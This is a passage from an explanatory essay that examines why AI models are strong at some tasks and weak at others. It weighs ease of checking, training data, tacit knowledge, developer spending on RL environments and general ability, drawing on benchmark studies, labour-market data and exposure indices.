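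For a larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. The reviewers also received 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% approval would score

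34 / 68 = 50%

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests. The difference looks larger when converted into time horizons. According to The Decoder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments, though METR considers these estimates less stable than its usual ones.

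Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed ordinary mistakes. The rest mostly had poor style or ignored the project's standards. METR doesn't regard this as a limit on what models can do, because each model had one try and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might remove many of the faults. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, and most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in quality. The newest of these models is more than a year old.

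Maintainers also rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted, perhaps because standards had changed or because reviewers disagree. An unwritten standard that people apply inconsistently is a noisy check, and Wei's account already predicts slow progress where checks are noisy.

### Writing the standards down

Maintainers can state many of their standards if someone pays them to. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, asked more than 20 maintainers to build a benchmark of 150 tasks. Each task took over 40 hours to build. The maintainer wrote a marking guide, then tested it by trying to get a good mark with deliberately bad code and by looking for good code that the guide would wrongly fail. Programs check whatever they can, and a language model marks the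 rest against the guide.

One task is to route every warning message in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if a programmer later changes the function to save warnings to a file, only the first line of a long warning will be saved. The maintainer counts this as a reason to reject the change, although the instructions never mention long warnings.

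On the 50 hardest tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, the best result when the benchmark appeared in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 later scored 29.3%, according to Anthropic's figures in Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*. The low scores reflect more than tacit knowledge, because the tasks are also hard in other ways and a change that fails for any serious reason scores zero.

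FrontierCode suggests that much of what maintainers know is know-how that nobody has written down. In the same 40 hours of work, they turned it into a written standard that a computer could use to check a model's work. But a marking guide can contain only what its author managed to express. If maintainers also have preferences that they can't explain, the benchmark leaves those preferences out, and a model could score 100% without meeting them.

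### Junior and senior workers

If models have absorbed what textbooks teach but lack what people learn on the job, they should compete more with recent graduates than with experienced staff. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such a pattern in American payroll records that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations with an exposure index, a score for how open a job's tasks are to being done by AI. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Compared with where it would be if it had kept pace, employment in the exposed occupations stood at

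0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

or 19% lower. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Companies had mostly hired fewer young people, and departures had not risen.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, score 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on how much they depend on codified knowledge, the kind that schools and manuals teach, and give each a second score for tacit knowledge. Employment grew more slowly for young people in occupations with more codified knowledge, and faster for mid-career and senior workers in occupations with more tacit knowledge.

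Other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Schaal cites one study in which firms that adopted AI cut early-career hiring by 22% (*A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, 2025).

But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the patterns they describe. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for this halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from 18 points to 9. The link with codified knowledge is then no longer statistically significant, though the link between tacit knowledge and senior employment remains. The gap is also much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, young people's employment grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed from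 2022 to 2024, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in the payroll sample was 13.2 points over the same years.

Even if AI did cause the whole gap, employment would be an indirect measure of what AI can do. Besides tacit knowledge, senior staff have clients who trust them, authority to approve other people's work and responsibility when it goes wrong. A company that is cutting costs can also stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over the checkable, routine tasks that used to justify hiring beginners, in which case the same figures would support the ease-of-checking explanation.

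Another problem with the scores for tacit knowledge is that a model may be able to learn a skill from transcripts even if people learn it through practice. The guide that GPT-5.4-mini received lists customer service as a tacit skill because people acquire it through practice. Yet customer service is one of the two occupations SIEPR uses to illustrate the losses among young workers, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an assistant passed on experts' habits in that same occupation.

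### Tacit skills that models already have

Most English speakers would say "a lovely old wooden table", not "a wooden old lovely table", but few could state the rule. Language models get the order right. They can also write a condolence letter and a complaint about parking in suitably different tones, a skill at least as hard to reduce to rules. In Prunty and colleagues' ratings, understanding other people ranked second of eight abilities, although people learn it largely through experience.

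Models can learn these skills because finished text shows them. The tone of a condolence letter is visible in its words, and the training data contain a vast number of letters and conversations. But scientists' choices, as von Werra noted, mostly go unrecorded. Whether a model can learn a skill therefore depends less on whether people can explain it than on whether their work leaves a record from which the model can infer it.

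Developers can also train a model on judgments that nobody explains. From people's choices between pairs of answers, a second model learns to give each answer a score *s*, usually by assuming that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A scores 1 point higher than B, 73% of people should prefer A, and if it scores 3 points higher, 95% should. The developers then use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. If people prefer warmer letters, warmth raises the score even though no rule mentions it.

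This works less well where tastes differ, because the score reflects what the people in the sample tend to like. Such training would reward a course website that most people find acceptable, and may do little to teach a model one demanding teacher's taste. That may partly explain why Mollick found Fable 5.2's first version of Auden's course accurate but joyless. This is a guess, though, since Anthropic may instead have put less effort into this kind of work.

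### A cause of its own?

AI can learn a skill even if people can't explain it. Strong chess players can't fully explain how they sense that a position is good. The computer that beat the world champion in 1997 relied mostly on searching huge numbers of positions, but AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program, learned to judge positions by playing against itself. It needed no explanations from people, because the rules of chess determine who has won. Conversely, AI can fail at a task even when the rules are fully explicit, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did when it broke formatting rules.

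When tacit knowledge holds AI back, it is probably mostly because the data is scarce and the checks are weak. To show that tacit knowledge has an effect of its own, researchers would need to compare two tasks with equally plentiful examples and equally good checks, and find that AI does worse at the one people can't explain how to do. AI's performance on both style and chess suggests that it would do no worse.

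Tacit knowledge could still be a useful predictor, because it helps explain why the data and the checks are missing. Researchers could also measure it before any AI attempts the task, by teaching one group of beginners from a written guide and having another group work beside an expert for the same number of hours. The further the first group falls behind, the more of the skill is tacit. A language model's rating of how tacit a job is, based only on the job title, is a much weaker measure.

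Missing context is a separate cause of failure. METR designs its time-horizon tasks so that they don't require knowledge of earlier conversations, which most real work depends on. A model that can finish a week-long task of this kind may still fail at a ten-minute job that depends on what a team decided in a meeting last Tuesday. A capable freelancer who had missed the meeting would fail too, so the failure is weak evidence that the model's abilities differ from a person's. Giving the model the meeting notes would fix the problem without any training, while more data or better checks during training would not. Missing context may explain part of the large gap that Naam found between METR's tasks and real work inside AI companies.

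## What developers choose to work on

Some of AI's weaknesses may persist only because no company has worked on them. Cognition paid software maintainers to turn their unwritten standards into marking guides, which took more than 40 hours per task, but companies have done this for few other trades. If the commercial explanation is right, AI should be best wherever companies have put the most data, computing power and staff time, and should have odd gaps elsewhere.

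Commercial demand and developer attention can differ, though this explanation often treats them as the same thing. Commercial demand is what customers will pay for. Developer attention is the data, computing power and staff time that companies direct at a task, whether or not anyone pays for the result. Coding has plenty of both. Competition mathematics has had a great deal of attention, although hardly anyone pays for answers to olympiad problems. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers, trace the current wave of reinforcement learning to OpenAI's o1, which trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Mathematics tasks are cheap to produce because they need only a question and an answer, with no simulated software around them.

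A company might also train a model on mathematics in the hope that the skill will carry over to paid work. One of the suppliers thought mathematics training carries over less well than other training.

### Karpathy's revision

Andrej Karpathy, who described the slow progress of driverless cars as a "march of nines", has changed the emphasis of his explanation for jaggedness. In *Verifiability* (November 2025), he argued that the best guide to which jobs computers would take in the 1980s was whether someone could specify the steps, while for today's AI it is whether a program can check the result.

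In April 2026, Karpathy added economics to his explanation. At an event for startup founders held by the investment firm Sequoia, he attributed jaggedness to some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care", according to the transcript he posted in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026). He said that companies build many environments for code because code is valuable, and that they have probably left out many other checkable tasks that are worth less. In a post about the talk, he went further and wrote that revenue and market size dictate what companies put into reinforcement learning. He also wrote that he was "not 100% satisfied" with this account.

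Karpathy's page also carries a summary of the talk by an AI model, which gives a rough formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

Karpathy read the summary before posting it, but the formula doesn't appear in the transcript. It also works badly if taken literally. Economic value can affect a model only by changing what developers do, so if a task is worth twice as much as another and gets twice the attention as a result, the formula counts the value twice and gives the task a fourfold advantage. The formula also predicts almost no spike in competition mathematics, because its direct economic value is close to zero.

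Karpathy said in the talk that almost everything can be made checkable to some extent. For example, a panel of AI judges could score essays. If he is right, a task may lack a good check because no company has paid to develop one.

### The chess example

Karpathy uses chess to illustrate how much developers' choices matter. OpenAI's models became much better at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Karpathy believes this happened because one person at OpenAI decided to add a large amount of chess data to the pretraining set, though some people took the improvement as a sign of general progress.

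OpenAI has confirmed part of this. An appendix to its paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) mentions that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, written as lists of moves, and only games with players rated 1800 or higher, a strong amateur level. Someone evidently selected these games, but the appendix doesn't give their number or mention GPT-3.5, so it can't show that the amount of chess data had grown. Data was also not the only influence, since the larger models in the GPT-4 family solved more chess puzzles than the smaller ones before any training on puzzles, even though the smaller ones had also seen chess games in pretraining.

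The improvement itself is doubtful. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, found that GPT-4 couldn't get through a game without illegal moves, while a version of GPT-3.5 called gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct beat Carlini and played thousands of moves without an illegal one. That version continues a text, whereas GPT-4 was a chatbot. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reports a theory from the blog Dynomight that presenting a game as a conversation makes a model's moves much worse. If that is right, GPT-4 may have been better at chess than it appeared in these games, and we can learn little about the two models' data by comparing them.

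Carlini's other tests do support the importance of data. The model was only about half as good at solving a position reached through a legal but very unlikely series of moves as it was at solving the same position reached through ordinary moves. A program that worked from the board alone would have done equally well both times. When Carlini began a game with a joke opening, in which White brings out the king on the second move, the model made the same move in reply, continuing the kind of game that people post online.

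### What the money buys

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year (cited in Barber and Denain). More than 35 startups now sell these environments, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Many are working copies of existing websites, where a model can practise ordering a meal or booking a room without doing any harm.

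| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| One task with its scoring rule | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computing power to train on one task | $2,400 |

The last figure comes from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. It assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, that each takes 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, and that a developer uses the task in five training runs:

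64 × 0.5 million × $15 per million = $480 per run

$480 × 5 = $2,400

Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it has an interest in showing that cheap ones waste computing power. Even so, environments are a small part of total spending. Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. Three hundred would cost about $6 million, while Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

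Human expertise costs more. *Feeding the machine* gives a rough estimate, from investors and industry insiders, that spending on training data exceeds $10 billion a year, nearly all of it from about five companies. Software engineers build the simulated software, while doctors, lawyers and financial analysts write the tasks, expected answers and marking guides. OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to help create GDPval, a test of work from 44 occupations. Surge, a large supplier of such people, draws on more than a million workers, according to Contrary Research.

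Companies also record people at work. Reuters reported in April 2026 that Meta had begun capturing its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screenshots. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) cites this as a way of training agents to do office work unaided.

Coding environments are the most sought after. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired failed startups just to turn their private code into practice tasks. Code is also unusually cheap to turn into tasks, because programmers have already written many of the checks. One automated system, SWE-rebench, started with 450,000 proposed changes from GitHub and ended with 21,336 usable tasks. Each task had to come with tests that failed before the programmer's repair and passed after it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. Nursing and event planning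 have no comparable store of tested answers, so the same budget produces fewer practice tasks there.

### Aiming at a benchmark

Developers can also target a particular test. Karpathy says companies have "patched" the old failure to count the letters in "strawberry", and gives the car-wash question as its successor. Mercor (2025), another company that supplies experts, even says reinforcement learning can "saturate any eval", meaning it can bring a model close to the top score on any test.

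Scores on some benchmarks, such as ClockBench and the ARC-AGI-3 games, have jumped within a year. Training for those benchmarks could explain the jumps, but so could general improvement in the models, and companies seldom reveal which benchmarks they trained for. A fairer test would compare each jump with progress on an equally hard benchmark released too late for anyone to train on.

Small experiments show more directly that models improve with practice. Olmo 3 got better at spelling after further training that included a few exercises with letters, and an open model improved with practice in Thinkingbox's simulated businesses. But the resulting skill can be narrow, as with the models that learned to read synthetic clocks but not photographs of real ones. A large gain on a targeted benchmark may therefore overstate how much the underlying ability has improved.

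### When an environment pays for itself

Teaching a model a task costs roughly the same whether ten people or ten million will use the result. Mercor contrasts filing a tax return, a cost that millions of people pay again every year, with teaching a model to file them, which a company pays for once. A developer out for profit would build an environment only if

N × v > F

where *F* is the cost of building it and training on it, *N* is the number of times customers will use the skill, and *v* is the extra profit from each use.

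Suppose that a developer wants a model to master an accounting program. It pays $300,000 for a detailed copy, $1,000 each for 500 tasks and $2,400 each for the computing power:

F = $300,000 + 500 × ($1,000 + $2,400) = $2 million

If each use brings in 50 cents of extra profit, the developer needs four million uses to recover the $2 million it spent. That takes about four weeks if a million people use the skill once a week, and nearly eight years if only 10,000 do, even if both groups' accounts are equally easy to check.

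Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) develop this argument into a theory of automation in *AI and Scale* and apply it to computer vision. They ran a training experiment to estimate the cost of adapting a vision model to a task, then fitted the theory to American data from 2023. Scale accounts for about 63% of the variation between tasks in how cheaply AI can do them compared with a worker. They project that 23% of firms, which account for 60% of employment, will use computer vision by 2035.

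These percentages depend on the assumptions of the model that produced them. Lashkari's March 2026 draft put the share due to scale at about three-quarters. The draft also relied on an AI's ratings of how complex each task is and how much error it allows.

Automation is much more likely to pay off when firms share the cost of adapting an AI system. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, examined 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations. If every firm had to adapt its own vision system, the tasks worth automating would account for only about 11% of the wages spent on these tasks. The share rises steeply if one supplier serves the whole economy. They also find that the last improvements in accuracy cost far more than the first, so a firm often does best to stop improving its system early and leave the difficult cases to people. AI may therefore remain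 mediocre at some tasks because further improvement would not be profitable.

Both studies are about firms that adapt a vision system to their own needs, so applying them to an AI company's choice of RL environments is an extension. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink support this extension by noting that the effect on jobs depends partly on whether the wages saved cover the cost of building the environment. They also find no clear link between an occupation's pay and how feasible it is to train AI for it, so the most valuable work is not simply the work that is easiest to check.

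AI use is concentrated enough in a few tasks for scale to matter when developers choose what to work on. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana, 2025) analysed four million conversations with Claude that Anthropic had matched to tasks in O*NET. Five percent of the tasks accounted for 59% of the use. The most common task made up 4.8% of conversations, about 800 times the share of the typical task.

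They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro score each task on 35 features, to find out what attracts people to AI. The feature most strongly correlated with use was whether a task requires new ideas, but the correlation was only 0.173, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in the rankings. Ease of checking was not among the features, so the study can't show how it compares. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, likewise found in a nationally representative survey of workers that exposure indexes explain only part of the pattern of use. Neither study measures ability, and people may ignore a model that is good at their work or use a poor one because it is cheap.

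General-purpose models weaken the fixed-cost argument, because a skill that a company pays to develop for one task can help with others. An accountant in a small trade may benefit from model training that a developer aimed at a much larger trade.

### Money without progress, and progress without money

AI does not seem to improve fastest where commercial demand is greatest. Household robots and driverless cars have both attracted very large investments because their potential markets are enormous, yet robots still fail at many chores and the cars took decades to reach the public.

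Coding offers a closer comparison, because the customers, companies and models are the same for every part of the work. Models have become very good at producing code that runs, but Karpathy still finds much of it bloated, repetitive and brittle. He couldn't get a model to simplify microGPT, his tiny program for training a language model. He suspects that training doesn't reward elegance, or doesn't reward it well enough. Ease of checking seems to explain this unevenness better than developers' attention to coding as a whole. But Karpathy sees no fundamental obstacle and says that the companies "just haven't done it yet", so their lack of attention to elegance in particular is also part of the explanation. FrontierCode took 40 hours of expert work per task, which may be why they have put it off.

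Using a computer through its screen is a less clear case. Anthropic has long given it priority, and OpenAI bought many copies of websites, but in 2025 METR found far shorter time horizons for computer use than for software tasks. The time horizons were doubling at a similar rate, though, so the shorter ones are not a sign of slow progress.

Mathematics is the best example of fast progress with little revenue. Developers' attention can explain that progress, but customer demand can't. Kourabi and Patel say that the OpenAI model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad benefited from large amounts of mathematical and coding data, and OpenAI later used a model to work on about 4,000 open problems. The timing fits this explanation less well. Around the start of 2026, months before the wave of solved problems, one of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that mathematics might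 be shrinking as an area for RL environments. However, a smaller share of a fast-growing budget can still be a larger sum, and companies may have moved the work to their own staff.

Developers' attention to one task may also make a model better at related tasks. Companies have little reason to train models on programs written in Whitespace, because there is almost no market for them. But the strongest models did well in rare languages like this once they had tools, mostly by writing Python, which companies care about a great deal. A defender of the attention explanation can count work on Python as attention to a related task. Unless the defender specifies in advance which tasks are related, though, the explanation has the same loophole as the one based on training data.

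### Which causes which?

One supplier told Barber and Denain that AI companies concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". This makes it hard to tell how much the companies' attention contributes to progress. If they invest where good checks make quick results likely, spending and progress will rise together even if the last few hundred million dollars made little difference. The spending is also partly a result of the ability it is supposed to explain. Once a model is good at coding, programmers pay for it, which gives the company the money and a reason to build more coding environments.

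Researchers can separate the effect of developers' attention from that of ease of checking by looking for differences in attention that are unrelated to how checkable a task is, such as differences between companies. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel described Anthropic as focused on code, though expanding into other areas, and OpenAI as spending more in total across many parallel projects. Those different priorities could explain why, by the autumn, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, a split that ease of checking can't account for. But this is only one comparison, the gap in software engineering is small, and Claude is also strong in mathematics.

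Disruptions among suppliers could provide a better test. Scale AI, once one of the largest sellers of training data, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024. After Meta took over much of the company, several of Meta's rivals largely stopped buying from it so that Meta wouldn't learn what data they wanted. That decision had nothing to do with how easy any task was to check. If a developer's progress then slowed only in the areas where it had depended most on Scale, that would be good evidence that attention has an effect of its own. Any slowdown might be small, because other suppliers soon took over much of Scale's business.

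Such a test needs records that companies keep secret. They pay four to five times as much for exclusive environments, and some build their own partly to hide their priorities. Outsiders may therefore infer those priorities from the results. When a model tells someone to walk to the car wash, for example, they may conclude that nobody at the company cared about such questions. Inferring priorities this way makes the explanation impossible to refute. Job advertisements for experts, or suppliers' sales in each field, would be a fairer measure if researchers collected them before the next model came out.

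## Separating predictors that move together

The explanations are hard to tell apart because many tasks have all the features that should help AI. Coding is the clearest case. Programs can test code, GitHub holds many examples of it, the work is entirely digital, programmers can break most of it into small steps, and customers pay well for the result. Calming a dispute between neighbours has almost none of these features. If AI is better at coding than at mediation, that supports all the explanations.

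Adding tasks helps less if the new ones follow the same pattern. Statisticians call this problem collinearity, and its effect is easy to calculate.

### What collinearity does to an estimate

Suppose that a researcher knows AI's success rate on several hundred tasks and has scored each task for ease of checking and for the amount of training data. A regression estimates how much each predictor matters by fitting

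success = b₀ + b₁ × checking + b₂ × data + error

The coefficient b₁ compares tasks that differ in ease of checking but have the same amount of data. If the two predictors have a correlation of *r*, such tasks become rarer as *r* rises, and the variance of each coefficient grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.9, this variance inflation factor is

1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.3

The standard error, which measures the typical error in an estimate, is the square root of the variance, so it grows by a factor of √5.3, or about 2.3.

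Suppose a regression estimates the effect of checking at 0.3, and the standard error would be 0.10 if the predictors were uncorrelated. The 95% confidence interval would then run from 0.10 to 0.50, so the researcher could conclude that checking matters. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error rises to 0.23 and the interval runs from −0.15 to 0.75, which includes zero. The researcher would need 5.3 times as many tasks to bring the standard error back to 0.10.

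The regression could still predict success well on tasks that follow the usual pattern. It would be least reliable on tasks that break the pattern, such as work with many records but no good way to check the results, and those are the tasks on which the explanations make different predictions.

Imprecise measurement can do more damage. Suppose that only training data affects success, that the checking scores are exact, and that a fifth of the variation in the data scores is noise. If checking and the true amount of data have a correlation of 0.9, the standardised regression coefficients will be 0.51 for checking and 0.48 for data. Checking looks like the stronger influence although it has no effect, because it tracks some of the variation in data that the noisy scores miss. Adding more tasks would make these estimates more precise without correcting the error. This is a real risk, since two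 teams' counts of GitHub's Python projects differed by a factor of more than 30.

In *FACET* (2026), a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, success generally fell as instructions got longer and as the marking programs checked more things. Longer instructions usually contained more requirements and more links between files, while broader checks made it more likely that a single omission would fail the whole task, so we can't tell from these results which feature made the tasks hard. In *VADE* (2026), finance tasks with fewer than five items to mark were easier, but beyond that point the pass rate stayed between 33% and 40% as the number of items grew. Perhaps a long list of requirements matters less when all the tasks come from one field, though the two sets of tasks differ in too many ways to be sure.

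### The RL feasibility index

In May 2026 Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink published an index of how feasible it would be to build an RL environment for each of 17,951 tasks in O*NET. They later revised it with newer models. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash in the revised version, first decides whether a task needs a human body. If so, the task scores zero, which happened to 43.9% of the tasks with valid scores. The model rates every other task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions:

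- how objectively someone can verify the result
- how cheaply software can simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information is available in digital form
- how similar one instance of the task is to the next
- how short the chain of dependent decisions is
- how often and how specifically feedback arrives
- how easily a program can operate the tools
- whether the work leaves a product that someone can grade

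If the average rating is *S*, the task's score is

(S − 1) / 9 × 100

An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance. In the first version, data entry keyers scored highest, at 71, and dishwashers scored zero.

Although the index is about reinforcement learning, it measures more than ease of checking. The chain of decisions is close to task length, and missing digital information includes both tacit knowledge and missing context. Averaging can also hide a critical weakness, since a task rated 1 for verification and 10 for everything else would score 87.5 even though nobody could reliably check the result.

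Few tasks are likely to have such a profile, because the ratings mostly rise and fall together. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink tested this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the ratings that accounts for the most variation, then repeats the search on the remaining variation. Among the 10,045 digital tasks with complete ratings, the first component accounts for 69% of the variation and gives all eight dimensions positive weight. The second accounts for 13% and consists almost entirely of tool access.

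These results also show how badly collinearity would affect a regression on the eight ratings. If λ is the size of each component (its eigenvalue), the average variance inflation factor is

(1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ + … + 1/λ₈) / 8 = 40.7 / 8 = 5.1

This is almost as high as in the example with two predictors. It would be tolerable with so many tasks, because 10,045 tasks would still be as informative as about 2,000 with uncorrelated ratings. A greater worry is that the ratings may be correlated because one model assigned them all. If the model associates bookkeeping with automation, it may rate bookkeeping highly on every dimension.

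### Agreement that depends on physical work

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared their index with the best-known exposure index, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. That index measures whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise.

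Across 894 occupations, the two indices have a correlation of 0.912. After Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink removed physical tasks, it dropped to 0.379. Most of the agreement was therefore about which jobs need a body. The lower figure is also fragile. In the first version of the study, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.15, and in the revised version it depends heavily on how much credit tasks get if AI would need extra software:

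| Credit for tasks that need extra software | Correlation, all tasks | Correlation, digital tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.576 | 0.549 |
| Half (the usual version) | 0.912 | 0.379 |
| Full | 0.888 | 0.005 |
| Half, with people rating exposure instead of GPT-4 | 0.854 | −0.102 |

Part of the fall in the third row is a ceiling effect, since 294 of the 847 remaining occupations reach the maximum exposure score when tasks that would need new software get full credit. How much credit to give them is a convention, and Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) argue in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that no data can settle the choice. Suppose a worker spends 20% of the time on tasks that a chatbot could speed up alone and 60% on tasks that would need new software. The job's exposure is 0.2 with no credit for the second group, 0.5 with half credit and 0.8 with full credit. When Mouchel and colleagues built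 their own exposure index, this choice determined whether it counted more or fewer exposed workers than the 2024 index.

With all tasks included, the two indices differ most clearly for monitoring and control work. Nuclear power reactor operators, railroad conductors and biomass power plant managers have low general exposure but high RL feasibility. Their work involves little text, but instruments quickly show whether it is going well, and software can simulate much of it. Microbiologists and chemical technicians have the opposite profile. Chief executives and musicians, whose results are hard to judge objectively, also had that profile in the first version.

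These occupations would make good test cases because the indices imply different things about them. But the list changes greatly when physical tasks are removed. Of the 150 occupations that then combined low exposure with high feasibility, only 17 had done so before. Of the 150 that combined high exposure with low feasibility, only 16 had. The human raters also disagreed sharply with GPT-4 about some jobs, such as medical transcriptionists, whose exposure they rated at 0.23 and GPT-4 rated at 0.87.

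### Schaal's four factors

In October 2025 Schaal published an index that scores several of the rival explanations separately. It covers about 19,000 O*NET tasks and is based on Erdil's essay about Moravec's paradox. Three language models rated each task from 0 to 2 on four factors:

- performance variance, or how much people differ in their ability at the task
- data abundance, or how much digital training data exists
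- tacit knowledge, or how much the task depends on intuition and experience that people struggle to express
- the algorithmic gap, or how far the brain's methods are better suited to the task than a neural network's

Schaal averaged the four with equal weight and counted an occupation's core tasks twice. On the resulting index, management, science and engineering were the most exposed fields, and maintenance, agriculture and construction were the least. The index correlates at 0.72 with Eloundou and colleagues'.

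Keeping the factors apart is an improvement because researchers can test each one separately. But the factors don't include ease of checking, so researchers can't use the index to compare the best-known explanation with its rivals. The RL feasibility index covers ease of checking, but none of its dimensions measures how much training data exists or how much a task is worth to developers. A researcher would have to combine the two indexes to compare these explanations.

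The factors also overlap heavily with nine earlier measures of automation and exposure, which together account for 68% to 75% of the variation in each factor. Tacit knowledge is negatively correlated with the other three factors, but Schaal's formula adds all four, so tacit knowledge partly offsets the others. Schaal also says in some passages that tacit knowledge rises with wages and in another that it falls with them, which makes the result for wages unusable.

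Schaal takes the high scores for management, science and similar work as support for Erdil's predictions. The support is weak because the scoring instructions were based on the same theory. Software debugging was also used in the instructions as an example of a task with abundant data, which Schaal acknowledges may have raised the scores for software work.

### Ratings without results

Language models assign the scores in both indices, and nobody has tested either index against measured AI performance on the same tasks. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink validated their prompt against confirmed cases of deployment, but they leave comparisons with human experts and observed automation for future work.

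Different models give similar ratings. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated their ratings with two other models, the occupation scores correlated at 0.965 to 0.971. Schaal's three models agreed less, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.81. The weakest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated only about 60% of the tasks successfully and gave high exposure ratings to almost any job with "technician" in its title. Agreement shows that a rating is repeatable, but the rating can still be wrong. Language models learn from much the same text, including the same opinions about which jobs AI will take, so they can make the same mistakes.

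Data on how people use AI provide only a limited independent test. Mouchel and colleagues used records of Claude conversations to adjust their index, but only 7.6% of the tasks they matched had any recorded use. A zero could mean that AI can't do the task, that workers haven't tried it, or that they use another product. The measure also counts use only for tasks that Eloundou and colleagues' index scores at 0.5 or more, so it partly assumes what it is supposed to test. Job advertisements are even less direct, because they reflect employers' decisions rather than AI's ability. The first version of the RL feasibility study found that openings fell by an extra 2.9% after ChatGPT's release for each standard deviation increase in feasibility, an effect that could be due to chance (p = 0.085).

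### Mostly one general ability?

A model's general ability may matter more than any feature of the tasks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied principal component analysis to models' benchmark results. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and its weights were all positive, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the rest. On this view, general ability accounts for most of the variation, and unevenness between tasks accounts for the remainder.

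The second component was of borderline statistical significance. It separated models that were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

In other studies, the first component accounted for 39% to 90% of the variation. The share was almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 models and ten benchmarks. It was only 39% in *CogBattery* (2026), which gave models a set of cognitive tests with human results for comparison. The share evidently depends heavily on the choice of tests. The *ADELE technical blog* similarly complains that one team found three separate abilities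 in models' results while another found only one.

A group of models released between 2019 and 2025 will show strong correlations between almost any two benchmarks, because the old models are bad at both and the new ones are good at both. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variation across 19 models and five benchmarks. Removing the trend with release date lowered the share to 77%, so newer models being better doesn't fully explain general ability.

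Krakauer also sees signs of specialisation beneath the general factor, because most of the correlations between benchmarks turned negative after its removal, with an average of −0.24. That average is almost what arithmetic alone would produce. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so what is left of each model's five scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. If the leftovers vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about

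−1 / (5 − 1) = −0.25

Competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding. This pattern may still be informative, but 19 models are too few to be sure.

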